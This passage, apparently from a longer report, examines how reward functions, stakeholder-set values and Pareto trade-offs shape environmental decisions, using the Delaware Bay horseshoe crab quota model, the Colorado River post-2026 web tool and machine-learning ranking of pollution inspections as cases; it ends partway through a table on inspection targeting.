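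The first model used dynamic programming, like the duck programme, to choose among five packages of male and female quotas. ASMFC began using it for the 2013 season, and year after year it recommended a harvest of 500,000 males and no females. The states' representatives on ASMFC's Horseshoe Crab Management Board make the final decision. They have allowed no female harvest since 2013 (ASMFC, 2025).

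By 2021 the modellers had another decade of data and better software, so they rebuilt the model. Outside reviewers endorsed the revision that year, according to ASMFC's timeline, and the Board adopted it in November 2022. Unlike its predecessor, the revised model recommended catching some females.

### How the revised model produces a quota

The revision replaced dynamic programming with approximate dynamic programming, which can handle crab and bird numbers that take any value. Analysts choose the general shape of a policy, leave a few numbers adjustable, and have a program search for the values that produce the most reward in simulation.

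A diagram in ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management in the Delaware Bay Region* (2026) shows the parts. One model estimates the number of crabs from trawl surveys and the number people remove, including crabs that die after being bled or discarded by fishers. Another estimates the number of red knots from counts, sightings of marked birds, surveys of spawning crabs and the amount of snow in the Arctic. The simulated environment consists of crab and red knot populations based on these two models. In each simulated year, a trial policy sets quotas from the current numbers of crabs and birds, the populations respond, and the reward function scores the year. The program repeats this over thousands of simulations, changing the policy's adjustable numbers and keeping the changes that raise the total score.

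In an invented example, the female quota is 210,000 multiplied by two fractions, one that rises with the number of crabs and one that rises with the number of birds. For today's populations, one trial policy might use fractions of 0.9 and 0.7, giving a quota of 132,300. A more cautious one might use 0.8 and 0.4, giving 67,200. The program compares the total reward that each policy earns over many simulated years, rather than the quotas themselves, and those years include some when the populations are much smaller or larger than they are now.

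This is closely related to reinforcement learning, which many researchers treat as a form of approximate dynamic programming. But the finished policy, like the simpler walleye policies, is easy to inspect, because anyone can read the female quota off a chart with crabs on one axis and birds on the other.

### What the reward favours

The revised model gives each year a harvest score, h, and a bird score, b, each from 0 to 1. It combines them as follows:

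reward = h + b + hb

| Harvest score | Bird score | Sum | Product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The product favors balance, but only weakly. Two scores of 0.5 beat a perfect score on one side and zero on the other, but two scores of 0.4 lose, and it takes about 0.41 on each side to tie. With a plain product, a full harvest with a bird score of zero could never beat two positive scores.

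The formula can also be written as (1 + h)(1 + b) − 1, which shows that a gain in either score adds more to the reward when the other score is higher. Raising the harvest score by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward when the bird score is 0, and 0.2 when it is 1.

The shape of the bird curve caused a more serious problem. In the 2021 version, the bird score was zero at low numbers, rose steeply from 90% of the old threshold (about 73,700 birds) and reached 1 at 81,900. The bay averaged only 46,028 red knots between 2011 and 2024, so the score was roughly zero. A fall from 46,000 to 20,000 would not have lowered that year's reward, and would have mattered only by making a later recovery to 74,000 less likely.

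Harvest still counted in full at these numbers because the formula adds the harvest score regardless of the bird score. In the first model, the value of catching females depended on the thresholds. Dropping that condition was a change in values, though it was made as part of a technical revision.

### The dispute over access and science

Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that represents conservation groups, complained that ASMFC had withheld the full model until the evening before the Board's vote in November 2022. By then the comment period was over, so people had commented on a model they could read about but not run. ASMFC received about 34,000 comments against harvesting female crabs. Form-letter campaigns can produce such totals, so they are a poor measure of public opinion, but the Board can use them to gauge how much opposition a decision will meet.

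Earthjustice also commissioned a review from Kevin Shoemaker, a population ecologist at the University of Nevada, Reno. His main criticism was that the model made the link between crabs and red knots far too weak, so it would forecast little harm to the birds even if the crabs collapsed. The modellers replied in 2024 and stood by their work, but in October 2025 Defenders of Wildlife was still describing a "flawed technical model" that vastly understated the birds' reliance on crabs.

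The monitoring data fit both accounts. The estimated number of female crabs rose from 3.77 million in 2006 to 19.38 million in 2024, while the number of red knots stayed roughly level over the last ten years of that period. A modeller can reasonably infer that crabs no longer limit the birds. A critic can reply that the birds eat the crabs' eggs, and that the density of eggs on the beaches may not have risen in proportion to the number of adults. More crab surveys won't resolve this disagreement without better data on eggs.

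Some stakeholders credit the model with the crabs' recovery. But the Board has banned female harvest since 2013, so the recovery is weak evidence of what would happen if fishers caught females again. It has been similarly hard to learn from the duck programme, because its seasons hardly vary. Mistakes would take longer to show up with horseshoe crabs, which need about ten years to mature.

The Board has rejected the recommended female harvest every year since it adopted the revised model. SeafoodSource's *ASMFC bans female horseshoe crab bait harvest in Delaware Bay* reports that the model recommended a harvest of 175,000 females in 2024, less than 1% of the estimated number in the bay. In October 2025 the Board voted 10–4 to allow only males for two years. ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Board Sets Male-Only Bait Harvest Specifications for Horseshoe Crabs* gives the limits for both 2026 and 2027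 as 500,000 males and no females. Duck managers, by contrast, have followed their model's general season every year since 1995.

### The 2025–26 stakeholder process

ASMFC held a stakeholder workshop in July 2024. Participants asked it to keep the harvest male-only for the time being and to refine the reward and utility functions "with stakeholder input" (ASMFC, 2025). ASMFC then hired Compass Resource Management, a Canadian consultancy, to run a new process based on structured decision-making. It advertised for participants and chose 14.

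Seven of the 14 participants came from industries that use the crabs: three bait fishers, two bait dealers and two employees of biomedical companies. The other seven came from conservation, with three representing the wider ecosystem, two the crabs and two the shorebirds. The process was open to critics such as David Mizrahi of New Jersey Audubon, a shorebird representative who had called the two-year limits "unfortunate" because he wanted longer protection.

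Compass Resource Management first interviewed the groups separately in October 2025, so that people could speak freely among their peers. Two online education sessions followed in December and January, in which modellers explained how the functions worked, how the 2009 and 2021 versions differed, why earlier groups had chosen particular thresholds, and how the model handled uncertainty. Members who missed a session could watch a recording.

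The group then met for two days in Ocean City, Maryland, at the end of January 2026. In one exercise, everyone had to argue both for banning female harvest permanently and for allowing it under some conditions, whatever they personally believed. Arguments for a ban included habitat loss, climate change and the other fish that feed on crab eggs. Arguments for allowing harvest included income for fishing families, the work of throwing females back, and the risk that closing the bay would push fishing elsewhere. That risk may be growing, because New York is phasing out its own harvest by 2029. The model covers only crabs from Delaware Bay, so it cannot account for damage outside the bay.

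When the facilitators needed a number, each person first answered alone through an online tool. The group then looked at the individual answers and the average, discussed why some differed, and could revise them before confirming a result. On February 23 the results went to two technical committees, made up of the model's developers and other scientists who advise ASMFC on the bay. The stakeholders met again online on April 14 to give their final views.

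### A higher value for female crabs

A female crab counts for more than a male in the harvest score. In the 2021 version, one female counted as two males. The facilitators asked the seven industry members how many males one female would be worth in the bait market over the next five years, requesting a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best estimate.

The biomedical members answered one, since both sexes yield equally useful blood. The fishers and dealers gave best estimates between about two and three, because females are larger, can bait more traps and work better for conch and eels. Their median was 2.65, and everyone, including the biomedical members, agreed to use it because the score concerns only bait. Five people answered for the bait trade, so the median is one person's estimate, though the others were fairly close to it.

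The change matters more than it may seem. The largest harvest that the model can recommend is 500,000 males and 210,000 females.

| | 2 males per female | 2.65 males per female |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the males | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Value of the females, in males | 420,000 | 556,500 |
| Total value, in males | 920,000 | 1,056,500 |
| Females' share of the total | 46% | 53% |
| Score for catching all the males and no females, if the maximum catch scores 1 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

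Females now account for more than half of the harvest score at the maximum catch, and a male-only season loses more of the available score than before. The process began because of opposition to female harvest, but it has increased the value of female harvest in the model. The new ratio is probably a better estimate of market value than the old one, and the conservation members accepted it.

The group did not change the maximum catches. Fishers and dealers were willing to see them rise if the science allowed it, and wanted at least to keep them in case the bait market recovered. A slump in that market has kept catches well below the limits since about 2020. Other members thought the public should come to trust the existing limits before they were raised.

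### A new curve for red knots

The seven conservation members set the bird curve. In the first exercise, they rated their satisfaction, from 0 to 100, with numbers of red knots between zero and 152,900. In the second, they rated how satisfied they would be with each number in 2050, given that the bay now has 40,000 to 50,000. Members thought their second answers better reflected their values, particularly their wish to avoid any fall from today's numbers.

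The group approved the use of average answers, but the modellers used medians, joining those for five population sizes into a curve that covers the whole range. The new curve penalises a decline from today's numbers and rises more gradually above them, which corrects the worst fault of the old one. In April all eight people who answered the poll accepted the new curve, though none chose the stronger option, "endorse".

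Changing the curve also changed what the equal weights in the reward mean. A perfect bird score used to require 81,900 birds. If the members were fully satisfied only near the top of the new range, a perfect score could now require nearly twice as many birds, while a perfect harvest score still requires the same catch. When a range changes this much, analysts using swing weights would ask people for the weights again. The group discussed giving birds more weight, but it never estimated a weight as it had estimated the ratio and the curve.

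### A threshold set by the technical committees

Members also worried that the model could never recommend a female harvest of exactly zero, even if crabs or birds became very scarce. The modellers explained that they had fitted it to historical data and that it never predicted populations close to zero. Some members still wanted a safeguard. The group preferred a threshold inside the model, either chosen by people or derived from the range of simulated populations, to a separate rule imposed by the Board. A threshold inside the model would preserve the model's ability to learn.

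The model will recommend no female harvest for the coming year if the estimated number of females falls below seven million. It has no equivalent threshold for males. ASMFC's *Committee Recommendations on Utility, Reward, and Harvest Policy Functions* (2026) confirms that the stakeholders did not propose the seven million figure. The technical committees asked their own members for a number and took the median.

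| Female crabs (millions) | What the number represents |
|---|---|
| 3.77 | Lowest estimate, from 2006 |
| 7.00 | New threshold |
| 7.80 | Predicted long-run population with no bait harvest |
| 11.20 | Threshold in the first model |
| 12.66 | Average estimate for 2017–2024 |
| 19.38 | Estimate for 2024 |

Two stakeholders opposed the figure in the first vote in April. They pointed out that the population would have to fall by about 63% before the safeguard applied, and wanted more allowance for errors in the estimates and for swings from year to year. The facilitators reminded the group that the model had no threshold and asked only whether people could support seven million for now. Nobody opposed that, but at least two members accepted it only as a stopgap and asked for a process to consider a higher figure.

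The drawback of a higher threshold depends on the disputed science. The model predicts that without any bait harvest the population would settle at 7.8 million females. If that is right, returning to a threshold of 11.2 million would close the female fishery most of the time, even with no overfishing. If recent numbers are a better guide to what the bay can support, a threshold of seven million would allow a severe decline before the female fishery closed.

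Choosing between these risks is partly a value judgement. Scientists can estimate how likely a collapse is at each population size, but the people affected should help decide how much risk to take. The facilitators had already used a suitable method for the ratio and the bird curve, and they could have applied it here by giving all 14 members the same list of benchmarks and asking each for a number.

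### The unchanged reward

Some members wanted the reward to include more than harvest and red knots. They suggested adding habitat quality, other shorebirds, and the number of female crabs left in the water, since their eggs feed fish as well as birds. Others proposed keeping the two existing scores but giving the bird score more weight.

ASMFC's staff and technical advisers replied that any new term had to be measurable, predictable and within the model's scope. The committees recommended no change; nine members endorsed the existing reward and one opposed it. The committees argued that red knots already indicate the state of the ecosystem, that the other proposed terms partly overlap with the existing ones, and that new factors would need more data, more modelling and another peer review.

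These arguments are stronger against some proposals than others. Habitat quality would need new data and models. Crab numbers would not need new data, because the model already estimates and forecasts them, and neither would giving more weight to the bird score. The argument about overlap is also weak for crab numbers, because they overlap with the bird score only to the extent that birds depend on crabs, and the critics think the model gets that dependence wrong.

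A term for crab numbers would probably have changed the recommendations more than the new bird curve will. Catching females leaves fewer in the water, so with this term the model would count the harvest as a loss even if its link between crabs and birds were weak. In the imaginary fishery, a small weight on living fish had a large effect for the same reason.

### What the final polls showed

At the final meeting, members could endorse, accept or oppose a proposal. Endorsing meant they fully supported it, accepting meant they could live with it and would support it outside the group, and opposing meant they could not support it. Members confirmed the new ratio and the existing catch limits, but no count was published.

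| Proposal | Endorse | Accept | Oppose | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the new red knot curve | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Set the threshold at seven million females for now | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Keep the reward as it is | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| Use the model's recommendations even if they include female harvest | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

For the first two proposals, "all respondents" means eight or nine of the fourteen workshop participants. Several of those who did not answer could have objected. The only respondent who opposed the reward wanted a term for crab numbers, more weight on ecology, or both.

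None of the three people who opposed following the model on female harvest gave a reason. Compass Resource Management suggests that they probably wanted scientists to resolve the disagreements first, or had other conditions for accepting female harvest, such as a thriving ecosystem. The slides for the Board list these as the opponents' rationale, with no indication that Compass inferred them. The inference is plausible, since some members had said at the workshop that they would not accept the model's recommendations until the scientific disputes were settled.

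The process could not settle those disputes because ASMFC had excluded the population science and the basic structure of the model. It had also excluded past management decisions. These limits kept the work manageable, since 14 people could hardly have rebuilt two population models in a few meetings, but they left the main objection to the model unaddressed.

The reward formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the model recommends harvesting 500,000 males and 175,000 females. At the new ratio, that harvest scores 0.91 and a male-only harvest scores 0.47. If the bird score is 0.30 with female harvest, banning female harvest earns a higher reward only if it raises the bird score to about 0.69. In a model where red knots barely respond to the number of crabs, sparing 175,000 females would raise the score far less than that, whatever curve the conservation members had drawn. Someone who thinks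 the link between crabs and red knots is much stronger in nature has good reason to accept the new curve and still oppose the recommendation.

Several supporters of the model also complained, reasonably, that the years of work people had put into it were a poor use of time if the Board was not going to follow the results. Most members wanted ASMFC to keep using and improving the model. They also recommended separate working sessions on egg density and habitat, and plain-language explanations that each group could share with the people it represents.

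### What the Board has done since

The Board received the report on May 5, 2026. It told the modellers to make the recommended changes and test the new functions against the existing model, and asked the technical committee to review the results and report at the next meeting (ASMFC, 2026). The Board did not vote on whether to adopt the changes. ASMFC's staff expected the modelling to take three to four months. If the Board then decided to go ahead, it would need to draft an addendum to the management plan, take public comments for 30 days and hold a final vote.

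The Horseshoe Crab Board made no decision over the summer. The agenda in Beal (2026), *ASMFC Summer Meeting*, included no session of the Board, and ASMFC (2026) lists none in its summary of the August meeting. ASMFC scheduled its annual meeting for November 8–12 in Newport, Rhode Island, but it is unclear whether the Board considered the revised model there. The Board was under little pressure to hurry because it had already set the limits for 2026 and 2027. The 2028 harvest is therefore likely to be the first that the revised model affects.

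## Showing trade-offs before priorities are fixed

The horseshoe crab group agreed on its new ratio, curve and threshold before anyone had calculated what harvests the revised model would recommend. Analysts can instead compute many good policies before the weights are set, show what each policy would give every group, and let people negotiate over the results. A crew member who can't put a value on a tonne of living fish can still judge whether a share of a 9,375-tonne quota would cover the mortgage.

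### The Pareto front

Three of the steady results worked out earlier for the imaginary fishery show what such a negotiation would be about.

| Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10,000 | – |
| 62,500 | 9,375 | 25% more stock, 6.25% less catch |
| 75,000 | 7,500 | 20% more stock, 20% less catch |

These options lie on the Pareto front, the set of options in which improving one objective always makes another worse. A steady stock of 40,000 tonnes is not on the front, because a stock of 60,000 yields the same 9,600 tonnes a year and leaves more fish for the terns. Analysts call the smaller stock "dominated". Every stock below 50,000 tonnes has a larger counterpart with the same catch, so the panel can discard that half of the range without making either side worse off.

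The crews might accept the first step in the table but refuse the second, which would reduce their catch by three times as many tonnes. The panel can debate this without anyone stating a weight. Once the panel has picked a point, the analyst can calculate the weight it implies. Choosing 62,500 tonnes means valuing a tonne left in the sea for a year as much as a tenth of a tonne caught, and members who find that absurd should reconsider their choice.

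Analysts could also trace the front by trying many weights. That works in this fishery, but it can miss good compromises elsewhere. Suppose one policy scores 10 for the crews and 0 for the birdwatchers, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 for each. The compromise is on the front, since neither side can do better without the other doing worse. But with any weights that add up to one, the compromise scores 4 and the better of the other two policies scores at least 5. Analysts using a weighted sum would therefore never choose the compromise, even if both sides would accept it to avoid ending up with nothing.

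### How programs search for the front

Evolutionary algorithms search for the whole front at once. Suppose a fishery policy consists of two numbers: the stock below which fishing stops, and the share of any surplus above it that the fleet may catch. The program starts with random pairs of numbers, simulates each policy and discards most of the dominated ones. It then combines the survivors and makes small random changes. For example, it might cross a policy that stops at 40,000 tonnes and takes half the surplus with one that stops at 60,000 and takes 80%, giving one that stops at 60,000 and takes half. A random change might then move 60,000 to 63,000. After thousands of rounds, the survivors should lie close to the front, although there is no guarantee that they are the best policies.

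Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective instead of adding them up at the start. The simplest version trains one policy for each of many sets of weights, but it can miss some compromises if it adds the weighted scores. Another version trains a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, so a panel could move a slider and see the policy change without waiting for new training. Other methods store a set of undominated results for each state. Reinforcement learning can use the outcome of every simulated year, whereas evolutionary search usually scores a policy only by its totals at the end of a run. This should help reinforcement learning with policies that have thousands of adjustable numbers.

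Multi-objective learning methods have not yet shown that advantage in water management. In 2025, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, by Zuzanna Osika and colleagues, compared them with specialised methods based on evolutionary search, using a simulation of the Nile basin. The evolutionary methods outperformed the leading learning methods, which scaled poorly to a problem of that size. The study covered only one river, and learning methods have had more than a year to improve, but for now a regulator with a dam to operate has better reason to start with evolutionary search.

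### Scoring policies across many futures

A front computed from one forecast may be wrong if the forecast is wrong. Adaptive management weights rival models by their probability, but on some problems experts can't agree on the probabilities even roughly. This is called deep uncertainty. Analysts can then test each policy in many possible futures and look for robust policies, which perform acceptably in most of those futures.

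*Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* (2023) describes many objective robust decision making, a common procedure. Analysts first define the objectives, the actions and the uncertain conditions. An evolutionary search, often run under historical conditions, then produces tens or hundreds of undominated policies. The analysts simulate each policy in several hundred futures, many of them harsher than anything on record, and look for the conditions that best predict failure. A search run under historical conditions may discard a policy that looks mediocre in them but would cope best with a severe drought.

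The result also depends on how analysts score robustness. In this invented example, three fishery policies produce the following yearly catches in four possible futures:

| Policy | Cool sea | Average sea | Warm sea | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Moderate | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Ambitious | 12,000 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The cautious policy has the best worst case, at 5,500 tonnes. If the fleet needs 7,000 tonnes to stay in business, the moderate policy is the most robust, because it reaches that level in three of the four futures. A third measure, regret, is the gap between a policy's result and the best result any policy achieves in the same future. The ambitious policy has the smallest maximum regret, at 3,500 tonnes, so each policy is best on one measure.

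Measures of robustness can also disagree in real cases. The 2023 paper recounts an earlier study of four connected water utilities, in which the policy that was most robust by a regret measure was among the least robust by the share of futures with acceptable results. At a workshop, seven of nine water managers changed their choice of policy when they saw the trade-offs among four objectives instead of two. This supports showing people results before fixing their priorities, but it also means that whoever decides which objectives to display can change what people choose.

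### The Colorado River web tool

American officials used this approach to prepare new rules for the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people in seven states, as well as to 30 tribes and Mexico. The river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, can together hold about 50 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). Powell stores water from the Upper Basin states of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and releases it downstream to Mead, which supplies the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada. The main rules for operating the two lakes dated from 2007 and were due to expire in 2026.

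The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, developed a public website with the University of Colorado and the company Virga Labs. Anyone could register, design a strategy for the two lakes and run it in a browser on the agency's own planning model, the Colorado River Simulation System. On its *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* page, the Bureau promised that all strategies would be anonymous and offered to model ideas the built-in options could not represent.

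Users chose one rule for releasing water from Powell and another for cutting deliveries from Mead. The slides for the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023) list six kinds of release rule and eight kinds of delivery rule, giving 48 combinations. Releases could change in steps or smoothly with Powell's water level, and users could adjust them for recent river flow or for the level of Mead. Delivery cuts could depend on Mead's level or on the water stored in several reservoirs together. Users then filled in the numbers, so they could, for example, cut deliveries by a million acre-feet whenever Mead fell below 1,050 feet, and cut them further after three dry years. They could also reserve water for the river's delta in Mexico.

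The model ran each strategy for 30 years in 8,400 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow, seven levels of Upper Basin demand and three sets of starting conditions. Some flows came from recent records and others from climate projections or a reconstructed 16th-century drought. Analysts used machine learning to group candidate sequences by pattern, then sampled across the groups to fill gaps. Users could define failure. In one demonstration, a strategy failed if either lake spent more than 20% of the first 20 years below a chosen level.

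The analysts picked the sequences for variety and didn't estimate how likely each one was. A strategy that succeeds in 80% of them doesn't have an 80% chance of success, though a user could easily read it that way. Adding more droughts to the set would lower the percentage even if nothing about the river changed.

Before the launch, Reclamation used an evolutionary algorithm called Borg to simulate about 250,000 strategies, and loaded about 200 of them into the tool as examples. Smith and Bonham (2025) explain in *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* that these examples also helped users test ideas anonymously. A state could explore a concession without its rivals knowing. Reclamation stressed that the examples were not its preferences, but it chose which strategies to include, and every user saw those first.

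The search covered ten of the 48 combinations. In preliminary comparisons, all ten gave a similar range of results and the same main trade-offs between stored water and deliveries, and between the two lakes. If that holds more widely, deciding the form of the rule matters less than deciding how much water to keep in reserve.

### How far users' strategies reached

The tool stayed open from December 2023 to March 2026. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the environmental impact statement for the new rules, the tool held more than 500 strategies. Reclamation does not specify whether this count includes the 200 or so examples, so users may have contributed only about 300. The agency did not treat use of the tool as formal input, but it drew on the strategies when developing the official alternatives. People had to write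 to the agency to make a formal proposal.

Smith and Bonham report that conservation groups, the National Park Service and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool to prepare their submissions. The letters posted on the Bureau of Reclamation's *Alternatives Development* page include a joint letter from seven conservation organisations, including the National Audubon Society and Trout Unlimited, and another from the two federal services. Reclamation held more than 60 meetings with states, tribes and others between March and October 2024 to refine their proposals.

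The conservation groups' proposal had the clearest effect, as it informed an official alternative first called Cooperative Conservation and later Maximum Operational Flexibility. John Berggren of Western Resource Advocates, one of the seven organisations, helped craft parts of it, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough*. Under this alternative, cuts to the Lower Basin would begin when seven reservoirs together fell below 80% of capacity, and would reach as much as four million acre-feet a year. Recent river flow would also affect the cuts. Users could build triggers of this kind in the tool. The alternative also included a shared pool of up to eight million acre-feet of conserved water, which the groups had to design outside the tool because it did not cover such pools.

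Another alternative, Enhanced Coordination, drew on ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others, so the two federal services' work with the tool may have influenced it too. Access to the same model as the government evidently helped well-organised groups write proposals that officials could analyse. The record contains no comparable case of an individual irrigator's or rafting guide's strategy becoming an alternative, but the strategies were anonymous, so outsiders could not have traced one that did.

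Reclamation chose none of these alternatives. Its preferred alternative first appeared in the final statement in July 2026, after public comment on the draft had closed. It is a ten-year framework that sets wide limits, such as annual releases from Powell between 5 and 12 million acre-feet, and leaves the specific rules to guidelines that will usually last two years. Reclamation borrowed concepts for it from the states and tribes. To test the framework alongside the other alternatives, Reclamation's analysts had to invent a set of rules that might fit it. Their finding that the framework is more robust than previous operations therefore applies only to those rules, and future guidelines could perform differently.

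### What the tool could not settle

The Interior Department, which oversees Reclamation, adopted the framework on August 21, 2026, together with guidelines for 2027 and 2028. The seven states had failed to agree on a long-term plan, even after the Interior Secretary brought their governors together several times. The department's *Record of Decision* (2026) sets a maximum for cuts to the Lower Basin but leaves their yearly size and division to the guidelines, under which agreements among the states will take priority.

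The main dispute is over who must use less water. Lower Basin states wanted all seven states to share mandatory cuts in dry years. Native News Online's *Feds release draft long term plans for Colorado River management* reports the Upper Basin's response that it already uses much less and should not face additional cuts. The web tool could not help much with this dispute because it varied Upper Basin demand as a factor outside users' control, left out voluntary conservation, and combined Lower Basin cuts into a single total.

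The division of that total matters enormously. The final impact statement includes two ways of sharing a cut of 1.5 million acre-feet a year, one that the Lower Basin states proposed in May 2026 for the next two years and one based on the legal priority of each state's water rights. Applying the statement's percentages gives these results:

| | States' proposal (acre-feet) | Legal priority (acre-feet) |
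|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 1,161,000 |
| California | 440,000 | 0 |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 89,000 |
| Mexico (assumed for modelling) | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The web tool would have shown these two columns as the same strategy, with the same reservoir levels and the same score on every measure of total deliveries. It would not have shown Arizona and California that each state's outcome differed by about 400,000 acre-feet between the two columns.

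Arizona's cut under the guidelines for 2027 and 2028 is also 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of the state's total supply, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). Nevada has sued the federal government, and Arizona joined the case in October. *Drawing a line in the sand* (Heath, 2026) describes the case as a fight over how the cuts are divided among the seven states. *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reports Arizona's argument that making the Lower Basin bear the cuts would devastate its economy.

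Upstream, new voluntary conservation programmes were moving ahead in November. But *Conservation Programs in the Colorado River’s Upper Basin Inch Forward* (Bolster, 2026) reports that the four states and the federal government still disagreed about how to credit and store the saved water, questions that had also been left for later in the tool.

These gaps don't show that the tool caused the talks to fail, or that a more complete one would have saved them. The states disagree about their legal rights, and a state that expects to win in court has little reason to accept a compromise because it performs well in the tool. The river has also shrunk. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts its average natural flow over the past seven years at 10.3 million acre-feet a year. Normal deliveries to the Lower Basin and Mexico take 9 million, and the lowest of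 the tool's five constant levels of Upper Basin demand adds 4 million, for a total of 13 million that no operating rule could supply for long.

The negotiations were also much less open than the modelling. The states met in private, and *Years of Colorado River talks failed to produce a deal* (Cohen, 2026) reports growing doubts about that process. Members of the public could test release rules for Lake Powell without learning which ones the negotiators were discussing. Private talks can make concessions easier, but they also left the tool's users unable to focus on the rules where their work might have mattered.

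### Limits of choosing from a front

A front shows the best options only among the policies that analysts included in the model. For example, if the fishery's simulated environment left out the harm from spring trawling, the chart would pair a steady catch of 7,500 tonnes with a stock of 50,000 tonnes. A spring closure would allow the same catch with 75,000 tonnes in the sea, giving the birdwatchers 50% more fish, but the chart would not show that option. Reclamation's offer to model unusual strategies was a sensible precaution, but people could request a missing strategy only if they knew it was missing.

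Missing objectives cause a similar problem. If the chart shows only stock and average catch, a policy with steady quotas may appear dominated by one with a slightly higher average catch but frequent closures. The program will then discard the steady policy before any crew member sees it. A panel should therefore agree on what to measure before the search, even if it sets the weights afterwards.

Adding every objective that anyone suggests makes the results harder to use and increases the computation needed. If ten objectives were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen policies would beat the other on all ten in only about 1 in 500 comparisons. Nearly every policy would then be on the front, so knowing that a policy is undominated would hardly narrow the choice.

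The usual chart for many objectives gives each one a vertical axis and draws each policy as a line across them. Lines that cross between two axes show a trade-off. This works for a handful of objectives, but researchers in the 2023 Colorado study calculated more than 50 robustness measures, too many to read on one chart. They spread the measures over several linked charts, so that selecting a policy on one highlighted it on the others. Users could also hide policies that missed a minimum level. The web tool offered more than 100 measures, and Reclamation ran six education sessions and two training sessions to help people use it. An organisation with a technical adviser would still get much more from such a tool than a farmer who had only an hour to spend on it.

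Someone also has to choose a point on the front. Reclamation judged that its preferred alternative "appropriately balances the tradeoffs", and it could not have settled that by calculation. The panel in the fishery could vote or bargain over the points, but it would face the same difficulties as it would over weights. If an official chooses instead, publishing the nearby options would let people see what they gave up. Birdwatchers told only that the regulator had chosen a balanced policy with 50,000 tonnes in the sea would not know that another 12,500 tonnes would have reduced the fleet's catch by 6.25%.

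## Choosing targets for tools that rank polluters and places

A tool that ranks sites by patterns in past records has no explicit reward function, so a family living beside a factory that inspectors never visit has no formula to question, whereas a birdwatcher who dislikes a quota can ask which weights produced it. Analysts collect records of past inspections and what the agency knew about each site beforehand, and a program looks for features that went with violations, such as the industry or earlier fines. It then scores every site, and inspectors start at the top of the list.

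Choices that look technical still involve value judgements. The outcome the program learns to predict determines which problems count, the records determine which sites it can learn about, and the cut-off determines how far down the list inspectors go. Participants need to discuss these choices.

### The same sites in a different order

Suppose a regulator can inspect three of the six sites below. All the numbers are invented.

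| Site | Chance of a serious violation | Residents affected if it happens | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village sewage plant | 80% | 200 | 160 |
| Gravel pit | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| Dairy | 60% | 1,500 | 900 |
| Fish processor | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| City metal plater | 30% | 6,000 | 1,800 |
| City sewage works | 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 |

If the tool ranks sites by the chance of a violation, inspectors visit the village plant, the gravel pit and the dairy, where they find 2.1 violations on average and the expected number of residents affected is 1,130. If it ranks them by expected harm, inspectors visit the city sewage works, the metal plater and the dairy, where they find 1.1 violations on average but the expected number of residents affected is 6,700.

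The village plant and the gravel pit drop off the list. Yet someone living beside the village plant is four times as likely to face a serious violation as someone beside the city works. Counting the people affected always favours cities, so villagers might reasonably ask for a guaranteed visit every few years.

The agency may prefer the first list because switching to the second would lower its hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation, from 70% to about 37%. A manager who judged inspectors by hit rate would think they had got worse.

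The fish processor comes fourth on both lists, so choosing one prediction target over the other would not help its neighbours. A budget for one more inspection would help them under either ranking. Neither list measures what an inspection would achieve. If the dairy would pay its fine and keep polluting, inspectors might protect more people by going somewhere else.

### Targeting water-pollution inspections

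Stanford University's *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) describes an early study of this kind by Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks. American regulators were responsible for more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and could inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year. The researchers trained models on past inspections, scored every facility and compared four ways of reallocating the visits. They predicted that inspectors would find up to seven times as many violations under the plan with the fewest constraints. They predicted about twice as many when every facility had a minimum chance of inspection and the plan respected differences between states' budgets.

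Those gains were predictions, but EPA has since field-tested a model for hazardous waste. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that its developers expected a 46% higher hit rate. They were unsure because their records covered only about 2% of sites, which inspectors had not chosen at random. In a national test against EPA's own choice of targets, the model raised the hit rate by 79%. This is good evidence that such models find violations, though a hit rate doesn't measure how much pollution the inspections prevented.

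*The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the prediction target changes. At the time, EPA aimed to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act by 2022. Broadly, a facility is in significant noncompliance if, within two quarters, it exceeds a limit by at least 40% twice (20% for toxic pollutants) or by any amount four times. Larger excesses don't change the classification. Yet among facilities with individual permits that were over their nitrogen limits, one accounted for about 40% of the total excess, when excess is measured as a percentage of the limit.

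The researchers used data on 40,594 permits to train two models with the same 27 inputs. One predicted the chance of significant noncompliance, and the other predicted how far a facility would exceed its limits. They then used each model to select the same number of facilities.

| | Ranked by chance of noncompliance | Ranked by size of excess |
|---|---|---|
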